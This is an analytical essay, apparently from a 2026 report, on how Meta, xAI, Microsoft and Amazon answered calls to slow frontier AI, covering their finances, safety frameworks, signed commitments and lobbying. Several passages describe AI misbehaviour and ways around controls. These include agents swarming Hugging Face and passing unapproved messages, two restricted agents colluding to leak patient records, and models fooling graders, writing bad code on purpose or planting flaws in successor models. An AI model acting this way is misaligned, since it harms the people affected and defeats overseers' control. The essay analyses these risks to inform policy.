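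Microsoft's commercial ties to Anthropic make Suleyman's stop condition harder to take at face value. He thinks that Anthropic's training could produce an AI nobody can control, and that nobody should build such an AI. Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic and pays for its models. Suleyman said in June that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" those payments, which would satisfy his principle, but he gave a financial reason. Because Microsoft buys Claude in large quantities and sells a rival to it, it has commercial reasons to call Claude unsafe. That does not make Suleyman wrong, and he had held the view for a year before he published the essay.

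### Models as insiders

In October Nadella made a different argument about control. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he thinks a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. In computer security, an insider is someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee with the password to the payroll system. Companies limit what each employee can access, keep records, and cut off anyone who behaves oddly, rather than trying to establish that every employee is honest.

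Nadella's approach is sensible, and it covers a gap in the Code. The Code is meant to make models trustworthy, but Nadella assumes that some will not be. His approach does not depend on anyone solving alignment, and a company can apply it to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as easily as to Microsoft's. Microsoft also sells tools for this, including a product for managing insider risk among staff.

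The comparison breaks down when models get faster or act in groups. A dishonest employee needs days to copy a database and usually works alone. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and they exchanged messages that nobody had approved. A manager who could stop any one of them would first have had to notice it. If the model is also better at computer security than the people watching it, the access limits become unreliable too.

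Neither Nadella's off switch nor a delayed release stops a company from training its next model. His argument could weaken the case for a slowdown, because if businesses can contain models they do not trust, developers have less reason to wait until the models deserve trust. Amodei fears that models will soon be too capable to contain this way.

### What a pause would do to Microsoft

Microsoft would probably lose less from a slowdown than Meta or SpaceX, and might gain.

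A pause would most obviously help Microsoft, like Meta, by letting its own models catch up, as long as the pause applied only above a set level of capability. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft's page for the Code still lists as its latest reasoning model, is medium-sized. In June Microsoft compared it with Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Claude model, rather than with Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduces the profit from filling the gap but does not eliminate it. Under the October 2025 agreement Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so a slowdown that hurt OpenAI's growth would hurt Microsoft too. If a customer moved $100 of spending from OpenAI to a Microsoft model, Microsoft would gain $100 in sales and lose its claim on $27 of OpenAI's. Costs and the rent that OpenAI pays for Microsoft's computers complicate the sum, but a part-owner usually still does better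 by taking the customer.

Microsoft's cloud income from OpenAI and Anthropic may matter more to it than its shares in them. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft is spending heavily on data centres on the assumption that demand will keep growing. If both companies trained less, some of that capacity would sit unused or be rented to others at lower prices. Musk is in a similar position because he also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, but Microsoft has many other customers.

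A limit on everyone's rate of improvement would suit Microsoft surprisingly well. It would keep Microsoft's models behind the leaders', but Microsoft is not relying on having the best general model. It sells cheaper models tuned for particular work, and says that one tuned for Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times more efficient. If the frontier moved more slowly, these models would stay good enough for longer, and customers would have less reason to pay for the newest ones. Amodei guesses that companies use only a small part of what AI can already do. If he is right, that also favors Microsoft more than almost any other company, because most large companies already use its software.

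Microsoft also depends less on OpenAI than it used to. Gizmodo's *Microsoft is exploiting legal fears to sell its powerful new AI model* reports that Microsoft relied heavily on the partnership until it began releasing its own models, after which the two companies gradually drifted apart. If OpenAI paused now, Microsoft would have its own models and more time to improve them, whereas a few years ago it would have had nothing new to sell.

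Nadella therefore gave up very little by welcoming pacing, and his welcome is weak evidence of what he would do if a slowdown hurt Microsoft. Suleyman's promise to stop is also weak evidence, since Microsoft is not yet building anything that would trigger it. Both men appear sincere. Suleyman held his views on containment before he took his job at Microsoft, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November when Meta did not. But they have not said that Microsoft would slow its own training if the leading labs slowed theirs. Unless it does, Microsoft is well placed to catch up during a pause that it supports.

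Microsoft could show that it means more than this without waiting for a treaty. It could let embedded evaluators watch the training of its next model, as Anthropic has. Microsoft is also a customer of OpenAI and Anthropic and offers their models to a very large number of businesses. It could refuse to offer any new model until outside evaluators had reported on how the developer trained it. That would delay sales for Microsoft as well as its suppliers, and it would put some force behind the mechanisms that Nadella said he wanted.

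## Amazon: Jassy and Garman on safety without a slowdown

Amazon took five days to join the argument over Amodei's essay. It had a lot at stake, because it builds its own models, owns part of Anthropic and rents Anthropic computers for training Claude. It first responded publicly on Thursday 17 September 2026, through a spokesperson rather than its chief executive, Andy Jassy.

### The September statement

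"We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," an Amazon spokesperson said, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Amazon wanted labs to release models only when they were ready and safe to use, after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards, but the spokesperson did not ask anyone to slow down. IT之家, relaying a Bloomberg report, names the spokesperson as Tom Parnell. He added that AI was already valuable to customers, which made it important to get this right, and that he expected the industry to work with government on suitable protections.

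Parnell also said, "There are risks if that doesn't happen collectively." Reuters and Cailian Press took "that" to mean progress in developing AI. IT之家 took it to mean testing and safeguards, which seems likelier because in its version the remark comes straight after the sentence about testing. If IT之家 is right, Amazon was asking for something like the common standards in Amodei's second step, without the limits on pace. That would go further than Zuckerberg, who trusts each lab to look after its own models.

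Parnell is right that safety and progress often go together. A bank will not let an untested agent make payments, so a developer that tests well will probably sell more. But the two conflict when testing takes longer than building. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every two months and evaluators need three months to examine one properly. Under Amazon's rule, the lab has to hold back each release until the evaluators finish, but it can keep training the next model meanwhile, as it could under Musk's scheme. Amodei wants labs to slow down in this situation, which Amazon's rule does not require.

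It is also unclear how much testing Amazon considers rigorous. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that Velocity Labs, a team in Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), took a new open-source model from concept to public release in less than a week. A small model may not need longer, and speed alone does not prove that the team skipped tests, but it left outsiders very little time to examine the model.

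Zuckerberg, Musk and Nadella answered Amodei under their own names, so people can hold them to what they wrote, but Jassy waited another five weeks to answer.

### Jassy on extinction, China and data centres

Jassy spoke for himself on 23 October on *The a16z Show*, a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has campaigned against strict regulation of them. He discussed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity and compared it with the threat to cybersecurity. He also warned that China would lead in AI if the United States did not build data centres, and described the demand Amazon is building them to meet.

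The risks of extinction and cyberattack overlap, because the swarm of agents that Amodei fears would do its damage by hacking. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched but takes hacking seriously therefore has good reason to worry about the same models. They may still prefer a different remedy, since companies can patch software and monitor their networks while new models keep arriving, as long as defenders can keep up.

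Jassy's warning about China concerns data centres, which a country could keep building throughout a slowdown and use to serve customers or test models more thoroughly. By Amodei's reasoning, this would even help, because more computing power would lengthen the lead that allows democracies to slow down.

The warning is also an argument against a slowdown because of who will pay for the buildings. Companies like Amazon build to meet forecast demand, much of which comes from labs that expect to train ever larger models. If the labs expected to train less, Amazon would find it harder to justify the construction. A cloud company therefore has a reason to oppose a slowdown even if its own models do not benefit from racing.

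Matt Garman, who runs AWS, has also talked about slowing down mostly in terms of data centres. Woollacott (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman says hostile nations are 'intentionally seeding misinformation'*, reports that he accused foreign states of spreading falsehoods about data centres in the United States "to trick us into slowing down". Hostile states certainly have a motive, but Americans can also oppose nearby data centres without foreign influence. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches*, reports that voters "overwhelmingly rejected" aggressive building in the November elections. It would be a pity if people extended Garman's suspicion to AI safety, since the best-known calls to pace frontier AI development came from people who build frontier AI.

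### Garman's emergency brake

Garman joined Amazon as an intern in 2005, before AWS existed, and became chief executive of AWS in June 2024. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* describes AWS as a roughly $150 billion-a-year business that underlies much of the AI boom. On 23 November, Garman published a 1,300-word blog post about how to make AI safe.

Garman argues that companies earn trust by engineering systems so that "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them", not by "making promises about our intentions". Cloud computing already works this way. AWS runs programs written by millions of strangers, some of them criminals, and isolates each customer's programs so that a malicious one cannot read another customer's data. Garman wants companies to treat AI the same way, much as Nadella wants them to treat it as an insider.

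He compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake. Drivers are glad to have one, but they rely on the ordinary brakes, the steering and the suspension, which engineers design to work together. For AI agents, he recommends the following:

- An agent should have, at most, the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.
- Developers should stress-test the controls around their models, because the software sometimes acts in unexpected ways.
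- Labs should monitor their models continuously and stop them from acting outside set boundaries.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* explains why agents need this more than earlier software did. Traditional programs follow fixed instructions, and people review what a chatbot writes before using it. An agent plans a series of actions and carries them out at machine speed, with real consequences, so a person may have no chance to step in.

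Garman is right about kill switches, because an agent may have deleted the database by the time somebody notices it misbehaving and presses the button. But Amodei asked for something closer to a speed limit than a kill switch. Cars with good brakes still need speed limits, because a faster car takes longer to stop and leaves the driver less time to react.

The comparison with cars also supports regulation more than Garman might like. Governments set standards for brakes and can order a recall when they fail. Under similar rules, AI developers would face compulsory tests, which Amodei has proposed, and officials could force a company to withdraw a model.

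It is unclear whether Garman thinks a lab should ever stop making new models. Bensinger reports him as warning that "hype" about AI safety can distract leaders from building better software that acts responsibly. The next sentence of the article is "He said that might include halting production of new models", even though others release theirs without proper testing or with poor safeguards. A reader can take "that" in two ways:

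1. Halting is part of building responsibly. Garman then accepts that a careful lab may have to stop while careless rivals continue, which is a unilateral delay of the kind Zuckerberg also accepts.
2. Halting is part of the hype. Garman then considers it a distraction, presumably because the careless rivals would carry on.

The words "even though" fit the first reading slightly better, but the second fits the rest of his argument. Moore (2026) reports in *'Get the foundation right'* that he urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. Neither reading amounts to support for a coordinated slowdown or a promise that Amazon would halt.

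Garman also had a commercial interest in his advice, since AWS would earn money from the controls he recommends and, if companies were as bold as he urges, from the agents too. Eight days after the post, he opened re:Invent, the annual AWS conference, where he put governance and security at the centre of the company's plans for agents, according to Kelly's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) describes AWS as betting that stronger safeguards and lower prices will win over businesses while Microsoft and Google close in on its lead. This interest does not make the advice bad, but Garman may not be the best person to ask whether companies should use fewer agents.

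### Where limits on permissions work

A December 2025 accident at Amazon tests Garman's rule. Customers in one of AWS's 39 regions briefly lost Cost Explorer, a service they use to track their spending. The *Financial Times* blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, and a senior Amazon employee told the paper that there had been two recent outages related to AI. Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. AWS told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

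If Amazon's account is entirely correct, it supports Garman's general point, since tighter permissions would have prevented the damage without anyone needing to understand Kiro's motives. But it also shows that his upper limit on agents' permissions is too high. An agent with exactly the engineer's permissions would have been within that limit and could still have caused the outage, because the engineer had too many. Only his stricter advice, to give agents far less access than people have, would have helped.

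Companies will find that advice hard to follow. Every restriction makes an agent a little less useful, and many employees have more access than they need. The extra access often does no harm, because people tend to ignore systems unrelated to their work. An agent that tries every available route to finish a task is more likely to use access everyone had forgotten about.

Limits on each agent also do not limit what several agents can do together. One agent might be able to read a hospital's patient records but not send anything outside, while another can send emails but not read the records. Each complies with Garman's rule, but the pair can leak the records if the first can leave notes where the second will find them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in much this way. An administrator would have to control the connections between agents as carefully as the agents' own permissions.

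These are reasons to apply Garman's advice more strictly, and even people who disagree about the larger danger accept its basic idea. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who is sceptical of doom, debated Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, in the autumn. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's July breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error, but Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni on AI* that they agreed an AI system should get only the access it needs. They also agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work, which is a problem for Garman unless governments require the controls he describes.

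### Risks during training

Garman's advice is mainly for businesses that use agents, whereas Amodei worries mainly about the labs that build them. Some of the same engineering also helps inside a lab. OpenAI was testing its agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and better isolation would have protected Hugging Face. Meta's testing accident came from a misconfiguration, and so did Kiro's, if Amazon is right. People who think such incidents are mostly human error can reasonably propose better engineering as the remedy.

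However, permissions limit what a model can access and do not change what it learns. A model can learn to fool its grader however well engineers isolate it. Once the company releases the model, customers give it some permissions so that it can do work for them. A coding agent needs permission to write code, and it can deliberately write bad code without exceeding that permission. A control that checks only access would not detect this.

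Recursive self-improvement makes this much harder. A lab that uses agents to build its next model has to let them edit training code and run experiments. Garman's rule would give each agent no more access than the researcher it works for, but that researcher's job is to change the model, so an agent could introduce a subtle flaw into the next generation without exceeding its permissions. The lab would have to judge the quality of the agents' work, which gets harder as they become better researchers than the people checking them.

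Controls around a model also do nothing once someone steals its weights. Amazon publishes open models, including Ergo, and people who download them can run them outside AWS, without Garman's safeguards.

Garman could reply that his post was advice to businesses and that Amazon deals with these dangers elsewhere, in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which covers severe risks from larger and more capable models. He could also extend his own approach to cover training by isolating the computers, recording what every agent does and requiring two people to approve a change. Those steps would be well worth taking, but he says that developers must stress-test their controls, and they would have to repeat the tests for each new model because isolation that contains one model may not contain a better hacker. If new models arrive faster than engineers can finish the tests, the company needs either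 more engineers or a slower pace of new models, so an engineer who took Garman's standards seriously could end up supporting Amodei's slowdown.

### A supplier to both sides

Amazon has invested in the two companies whose chief executives most prominently asked for pacing, and both are large Amazon customers. According to Cailian Press, Amazon said in April that it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, including a new $5 billion, and would invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain commercial targets. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

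In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS) over seven years. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its AWS contract over eight years.

If the two labs spread these purchases evenly, they would pay Amazon about $27 billion a year, nearly a fifth of AWS's present revenue. This is only a rough guide, because they will not spend evenly and AWS will probably grow. But the sum is large enough that Amazon could not ignore a slowdown that reduced it.

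How much a slowdown would reduce Amazon's income from the labs depends mostly on what the labs did with computers they no longer needed for training. A short delay like Anthropic's six weeks hardly matters to a ten-year promise. In a longer slowdown, the labs could use the same machines to serve customers, and Amazon would earn as much. Amazon is safer than SpaceX, which Anthropic will soon be able to leave at short notice. Amazon would lose if businesses stopped buying more AI because the models had stopped getting much better. Amodei guesses that businesses use little of today's AI, which suggests that this would not happen soon.

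Amazon's investments are more exposed to a slowdown. Anthropic went public in November, so anything that might slow its growth can now affect its share price and the value of Amazon's stake. If Anthropic slowed down, it might also miss the commercial targets on which Amazon's remaining $20 billion depends. Amazon would then keep that money, and Anthropic would have less to spend, including on AWS.

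Amazon cares less than Meta or xAI about which lab wins because its Bedrock service offers businesses models from many companies, including its competitors. A customer who switches from Claude to another model on Bedrock still pays Amazon. This probably explains why its September statement was mild. Amazon had little reason to attack Amodei, who runs one of its most important customers, or to help him slow the whole market.

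### Catching up within a year

Amazon also wants to compete with its customers. Its artificial general intelligence unit builds the Nova models, which IT之家 says people do not usually consider direct rivals to the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese companies. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models, admitted in June 2026 that they were behind and said he hoped to catch up within a year.

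That target is ambitious unless the leaders slow down. If Amazon is six months behind, catching up in a year means making 18 months of progress in 12, or improving one and a half times as fast as the leaders. If the leaders halved their pace, they would make only six months of progress in that year, and Amazon could catch up by moving at their old speed.

DeSantis's hope doesn't fit with an equal slowdown unless Amazon got an exemption, but a slowdown by the leaders alone would suit it very well. Amazon has not said which kind it would accept. Its September statement rules out neither, because it is about releases, not speed.

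Others at Amazon seem less interested in catching up. Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer, thinks there is no need to chase the strongest model, according to 钛媒体's *Werner Vogels谈亚马逊的AI理念*, a Chinese article published in October. He wants to control costs, set firm limits on agents and leave the final judgement to people. This is sensible advice for a business buying AI. If Amazon also followed it when building AI, it would have little need to catch up, and doing so would take sales from two companies it partly owns.

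As a cloud supplier, Amazon could also help confirm that a lab had postponed a large training run, which Meta could not do. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is using, for how long and how heavily, which is information the customer's rivals don't have. Amazon is Anthropic's primary training partner and now supplies OpenAI too.

Amazon would be an imperfect witness because labs use several suppliers, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, so it would see only part of the work. Amazon could not tell from heavy chip use alone whether a lab was training a new model or running an old one for millions of customers, though traffic patterns between the chips may offer clues. Customers would object to their supplier reporting on them, especially one that sells competing models. A government or an independent auditor would probably have to collect the information under strict rules. Neither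 Jassy nor Garman has offered to provide it, although Garman's principle that trust should rest on engineering instead of promises is a good argument for doing so.

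## What the four companies have signed about stopping

A signed document is harder to revise than a chief executive's stated views on slowing down. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have all made written promises about dangerous models, and made some of those promises to governments. Each company also publishes a frontier safety framework, its own rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards or a halt.

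| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed | Not on the list |
| xAI | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed | Not on the list |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Not on the list |

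Only the oldest of these has all four signatures, and on paper it is also the strictest.

### The promise made at Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at an AI safety summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon and Microsoft among them, and Meta and xAI also signed. The British government added more companies in February 2025, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

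Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that safeguards had brought the risk back down. If no safeguard could do this, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

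The most important word in the Seoul promise is "develop", because a company that kept the promise would have to stop training models as well as releasing them. Musk's testing scheme and Amazon's September statement concern only releases.

The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* summarised the clause as a promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks cannot be mitigated. That makes it sound stricter than it is, because a company can leave a risk unmitigated if it decides the risk is tolerable. The promise is also voluntary. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as proposed, not enacted.

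### Four frameworks

The signatories also promised to publish frameworks that put the commitments into practice. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon did so in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and a full version in August.

Microsoft stayed closest to the Seoul wording. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers three kinds of capability: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research. Microsoft runs general benchmarks first and examines a model in depth only if the results suggest it may have one of these capabilities. It then grades the model from low to critical, and a high or critical grade requires stronger safeguards. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. The executives responsible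 for AI governance, or people they appoint, make the decision.

This supplies some of the detail missing from Suleyman's promise to stop, though the executives still decide when to give up on a model.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 also provided for halting development. Meta began with outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the spread of powerful biological weapons or the automated hacking of a well-defended company, and asked how much a model would contribute to them. It would not release a model that gave attackers significant help. If a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the instruction was "Stop development". Senior leaders would decide. The framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not models that escape their makers' control. When it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta moved to an updated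 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it said sets thresholds for deployment.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 is the only one of the four with plain numbers. xAI will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests, such as questions about making biological weapons. To guard against loss of control, xAI relies partly on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and requires a model to lie less than half the time.

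Outsiders can check whether xAI has kept to its numerical limits, and the other three companies offer nothing as clear. But the limit on lying is very loose. xAI reported a lying rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4 and 49 per cent for one version of its successor, Grok 4.1, so the newer model was less honest and still passed. Both limits are conditions for deployment. xAI also names people responsible for each type of risk and lists a temporary shutdown among its possible responses to an emergency.

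Amazon presents its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as consistent with the Seoul commitments, but it kept only half of the clause. It promises that "we will not deploy" a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, and makes no promise to stop developing one. Its three thresholds are:

- **Weapons:** the model could guide someone without expertise to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
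- **Hacking:** the model could help someone with roughly a student's knowledge to find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them.
- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

A ban on deployment does little about the last of these, a model that can replace AI researchers, because such a model is most dangerous, and most valuable to its owner, inside the company. Amazon could keep its promise by not selling the model and still use it to build a better one, which is the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow. The threshold is also so high that a laboratory where AI did nine-tenths of the research would not have reached it.

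The team that tests the models reports any result above a threshold to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice-president who is in charge of developing the models and whose launch the result would delay. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make a "go/no-go decision".

Amazon does use outside testers. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published in November 2025, Amazon still pointed to this version of the framework. It wrote that METR had tested Amazon's Nova Premier model for the ability to automate AI research, and that the firm Nemesys Insights had assessed the weapons risk. Testing a model before release gives METR a much narrower view than an embedded evaluator would have.

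| Company and version | Dangers covered | What the company says it will stop | Who decides | What it compares the model with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Weapons, hacking, autonomy | "pause development and deployment" | Executives responsible for AI governance | Tools already available, including open-weight models |
| Meta, February 2025 (since updated) | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | "Stop development" at the top level; no release at the level below | Senior leaders | What attackers could do without the model |
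| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Deployment | xAI, with a named owner for each risk | Fixed limits |
| Amazon, 2025 | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research | "we will not deploy" | Senior leaders | Publicly available research and tools |

### How a rival's release can loosen the rules

The last column of the table contains a loophole. Amazon counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and Microsoft and Meta make similar comparisons.

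There is a good reason for this. If a criminal can already download a model that explains how to break into a hospital's computers, Amazon protects nobody by withholding an equally capable one. But it also means that a careless competitor can relax everyone else's rules. If one company publishes the weights of a model that turns beginners into competent hackers, a second company with an equally good model can truthfully report that its own adds nothing to the danger and release it, and so can a third. Only the first company added to the danger, and it may not have set itself a threshold.

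This matters especially for companies that are behind. By the time their models reach a dangerous level, the leading companies have usually been selling something similar for months. Amazon would have to decide whether a rival's paid service counts as a publicly available tool. If it does, Amazon's thresholds may rarely apply.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included a more explicit version of the same exception, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Amazon has no such clause, but its comparison with available tools can have much the same effect.

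A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave the frameworks legal force. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Meta's planned spending on computing capacity in 2026 comes to about that much every four minutes. The law also allows a company to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law is useful because it punishes a company for secretly breaking its rules, but a company can still weaken those rules openly without penalty.

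### The EU code and the Paris Call

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to law. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to keep developing, selling or using one of the most capable models only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Like the Seoul clause, this promise covers development and leaves the first judgement to the company, but under the code a regulator can challenge that judgement.

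Amazon and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, which fits Musk's habit of accepting safety tests while objecting to other regulation. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went well beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the Act. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model in the EU. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which the Commission was due to gain the power to impose on makers of general-purpose models in August 2026. These powers are the strongest outside control that any of the four companies faces, but they mainly govern access to the European market, so a company that withdrew a model there could still train the next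 one in the United States.

The Paris Call has less legal force but addresses halting more directly. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026. The text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits developers to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". These mechanisms must work "during training and internal use" as well as after release, and the examples include pauses.

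A company can build a shutdown mechanism without agreeing when to use it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks teeth. Developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models only "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices", so a company with weak practices can keep them. The signatories also agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help them share warnings about serious incidents.

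The declaration also sets no limit on how fast companies may improve their models. The version on the French presidency's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), names verification as an urgent need, but the text in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. The addition is welcome because Amodei's plan depends on verification, but the signatories did not agree on who would verify what.

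Microsoft signed the declaration, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Brad Smith, took part in the discussions by video. Meta and Google did not sign, and neither xAI nor Amazon is on the Canadian or the Dutch list. The Canadian government wrote on the day that the declaration remained open to new endorsements, so the missing companies may have been reluctant or may just not have signed yet. Meta in particular might have been bothered by a passage in which developers acknowledged the risk of people removing the safeguards from models, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open weights. But the passage does not restrict open releases, and Hugging Face, whose business depends on them, signed.

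### The White House accord

Zuckerberg, Musk and Nadella attended the White House lunch on 29 September, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, came instead of Jassy. Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were also there. Zuckerberg and Musk signed the accord that Zuckerberg had drafted, and Stan reported that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. The signatories begin by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to what Zuckerberg had written two weeks earlier when he refused a coordinated slowdown. They then promise four layers of control:

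1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

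This is better than the frameworks in some respects. It covers training, and it deals with models that attack systems without being asked to, which Meta's 2025 framework and Amazon's thresholds largely leave out. The monitoring, if applied properly, might have caught the fault in the test environment that let Meta's model break into another company.

But the auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company that sets a weak control and follows it passes the audit. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the founders of Meta and xAI control their companies.

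The signatories face few consequences if they fall short. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*) quote Speaker Mike Johnson calling the accord a statement of principles with voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, but the text has each company police itself. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) report that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures, that Trump planned to name about ten people to oversee the accord, and that he had promised earlier that day never to "stifle" the technology.

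The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve. These meetings would be a natural place to discuss the pace of development. But competition law is still an obstacle, and Zuckerberg and Huang, who did most to bring about the accord, both oppose slowing down together.

Microsoft and Amazon gave up little by not signing, since their other commitments are stricter in some respects. The missing signatures do not prove that they are less careful than Meta.

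### Spending on AI laws

A company can leave or rewrite a voluntary agreement, so its efforts to shape the law may be better evidence of its intentions. Meta has spent the most openly on politics. In August and September 2025 it announced two super PACs, one focused on California and the other on other states. These American political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into its campaign to elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry. Meta argues that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China.

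Meta has paid to elect people who are less likely to regulate AI at all, and legislators would have to pass any law that bound Meta to a slowdown. Most of the state bills concern matters such as chatbots, children and transparency, so Meta was not spending this money to defeat a pause. Zuckerberg could oppose fifty sets of state rules and still support a single national one, but he has not proposed a national law on the pace of development to replace them.

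Microsoft and Amazon have mostly used ordinary lobbying. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Microsoft's lobbying fits poorly with its proposal two years earlier that governments license the most capable models. A licence would have let an official refuse permission, which is more than Microsoft now asks for.

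Musk's record is mixed. He backed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but in December 2025 xAI sued the state over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The lawsuit was about trade secrets and free speech, and winning it would not have sped up Grok's development. He has also given very large sums to Republican candidates, for reasons that go well beyond AI.

### Joining a pause that someone else calls

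Where Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon promises to stop in these documents, it promises to do so if it finds a danger in its own model. None of the documents obliges a company to stop because another company has stopped, or because the public or other laboratories have asked for a pause.

The Paris Call is the closest Microsoft comes to an exception. Its signatories promised "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, at every stage of a model's life. If such an authority limited the pace of development, as Amodei wants American law to do, Microsoft would already have promised to obey. This promise adds little to the duty the law would create, and the United States has neither signed the declaration nor set a limit.

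The rules also don't tighten when a rival shows restraint, though a rival's carelessness can loosen Amazon's thresholds by improving publicly available tools. Suppose OpenAI stopped after finding that its next model could design a pathogen. Microsoft's model, several months behind, would still pass the company's tests, so Microsoft could continue under its framework until its model caught up with OpenAI's.

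A company that wanted to support a pause could change this with a short addition to its framework, promising to stop training models above a stated level whenever named competitors had stopped and an outside evaluator had confirmed it. The company would give up nothing unless the others stopped first, and the promise would remove one of their main reasons for not stopping. Competition law might prevent this too, but Musk and Nadella, who both spoke well of slowing down, could ask the US government for permission to make the promise.

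## What the companies did while OpenAI paused, and what a longer pause would reward

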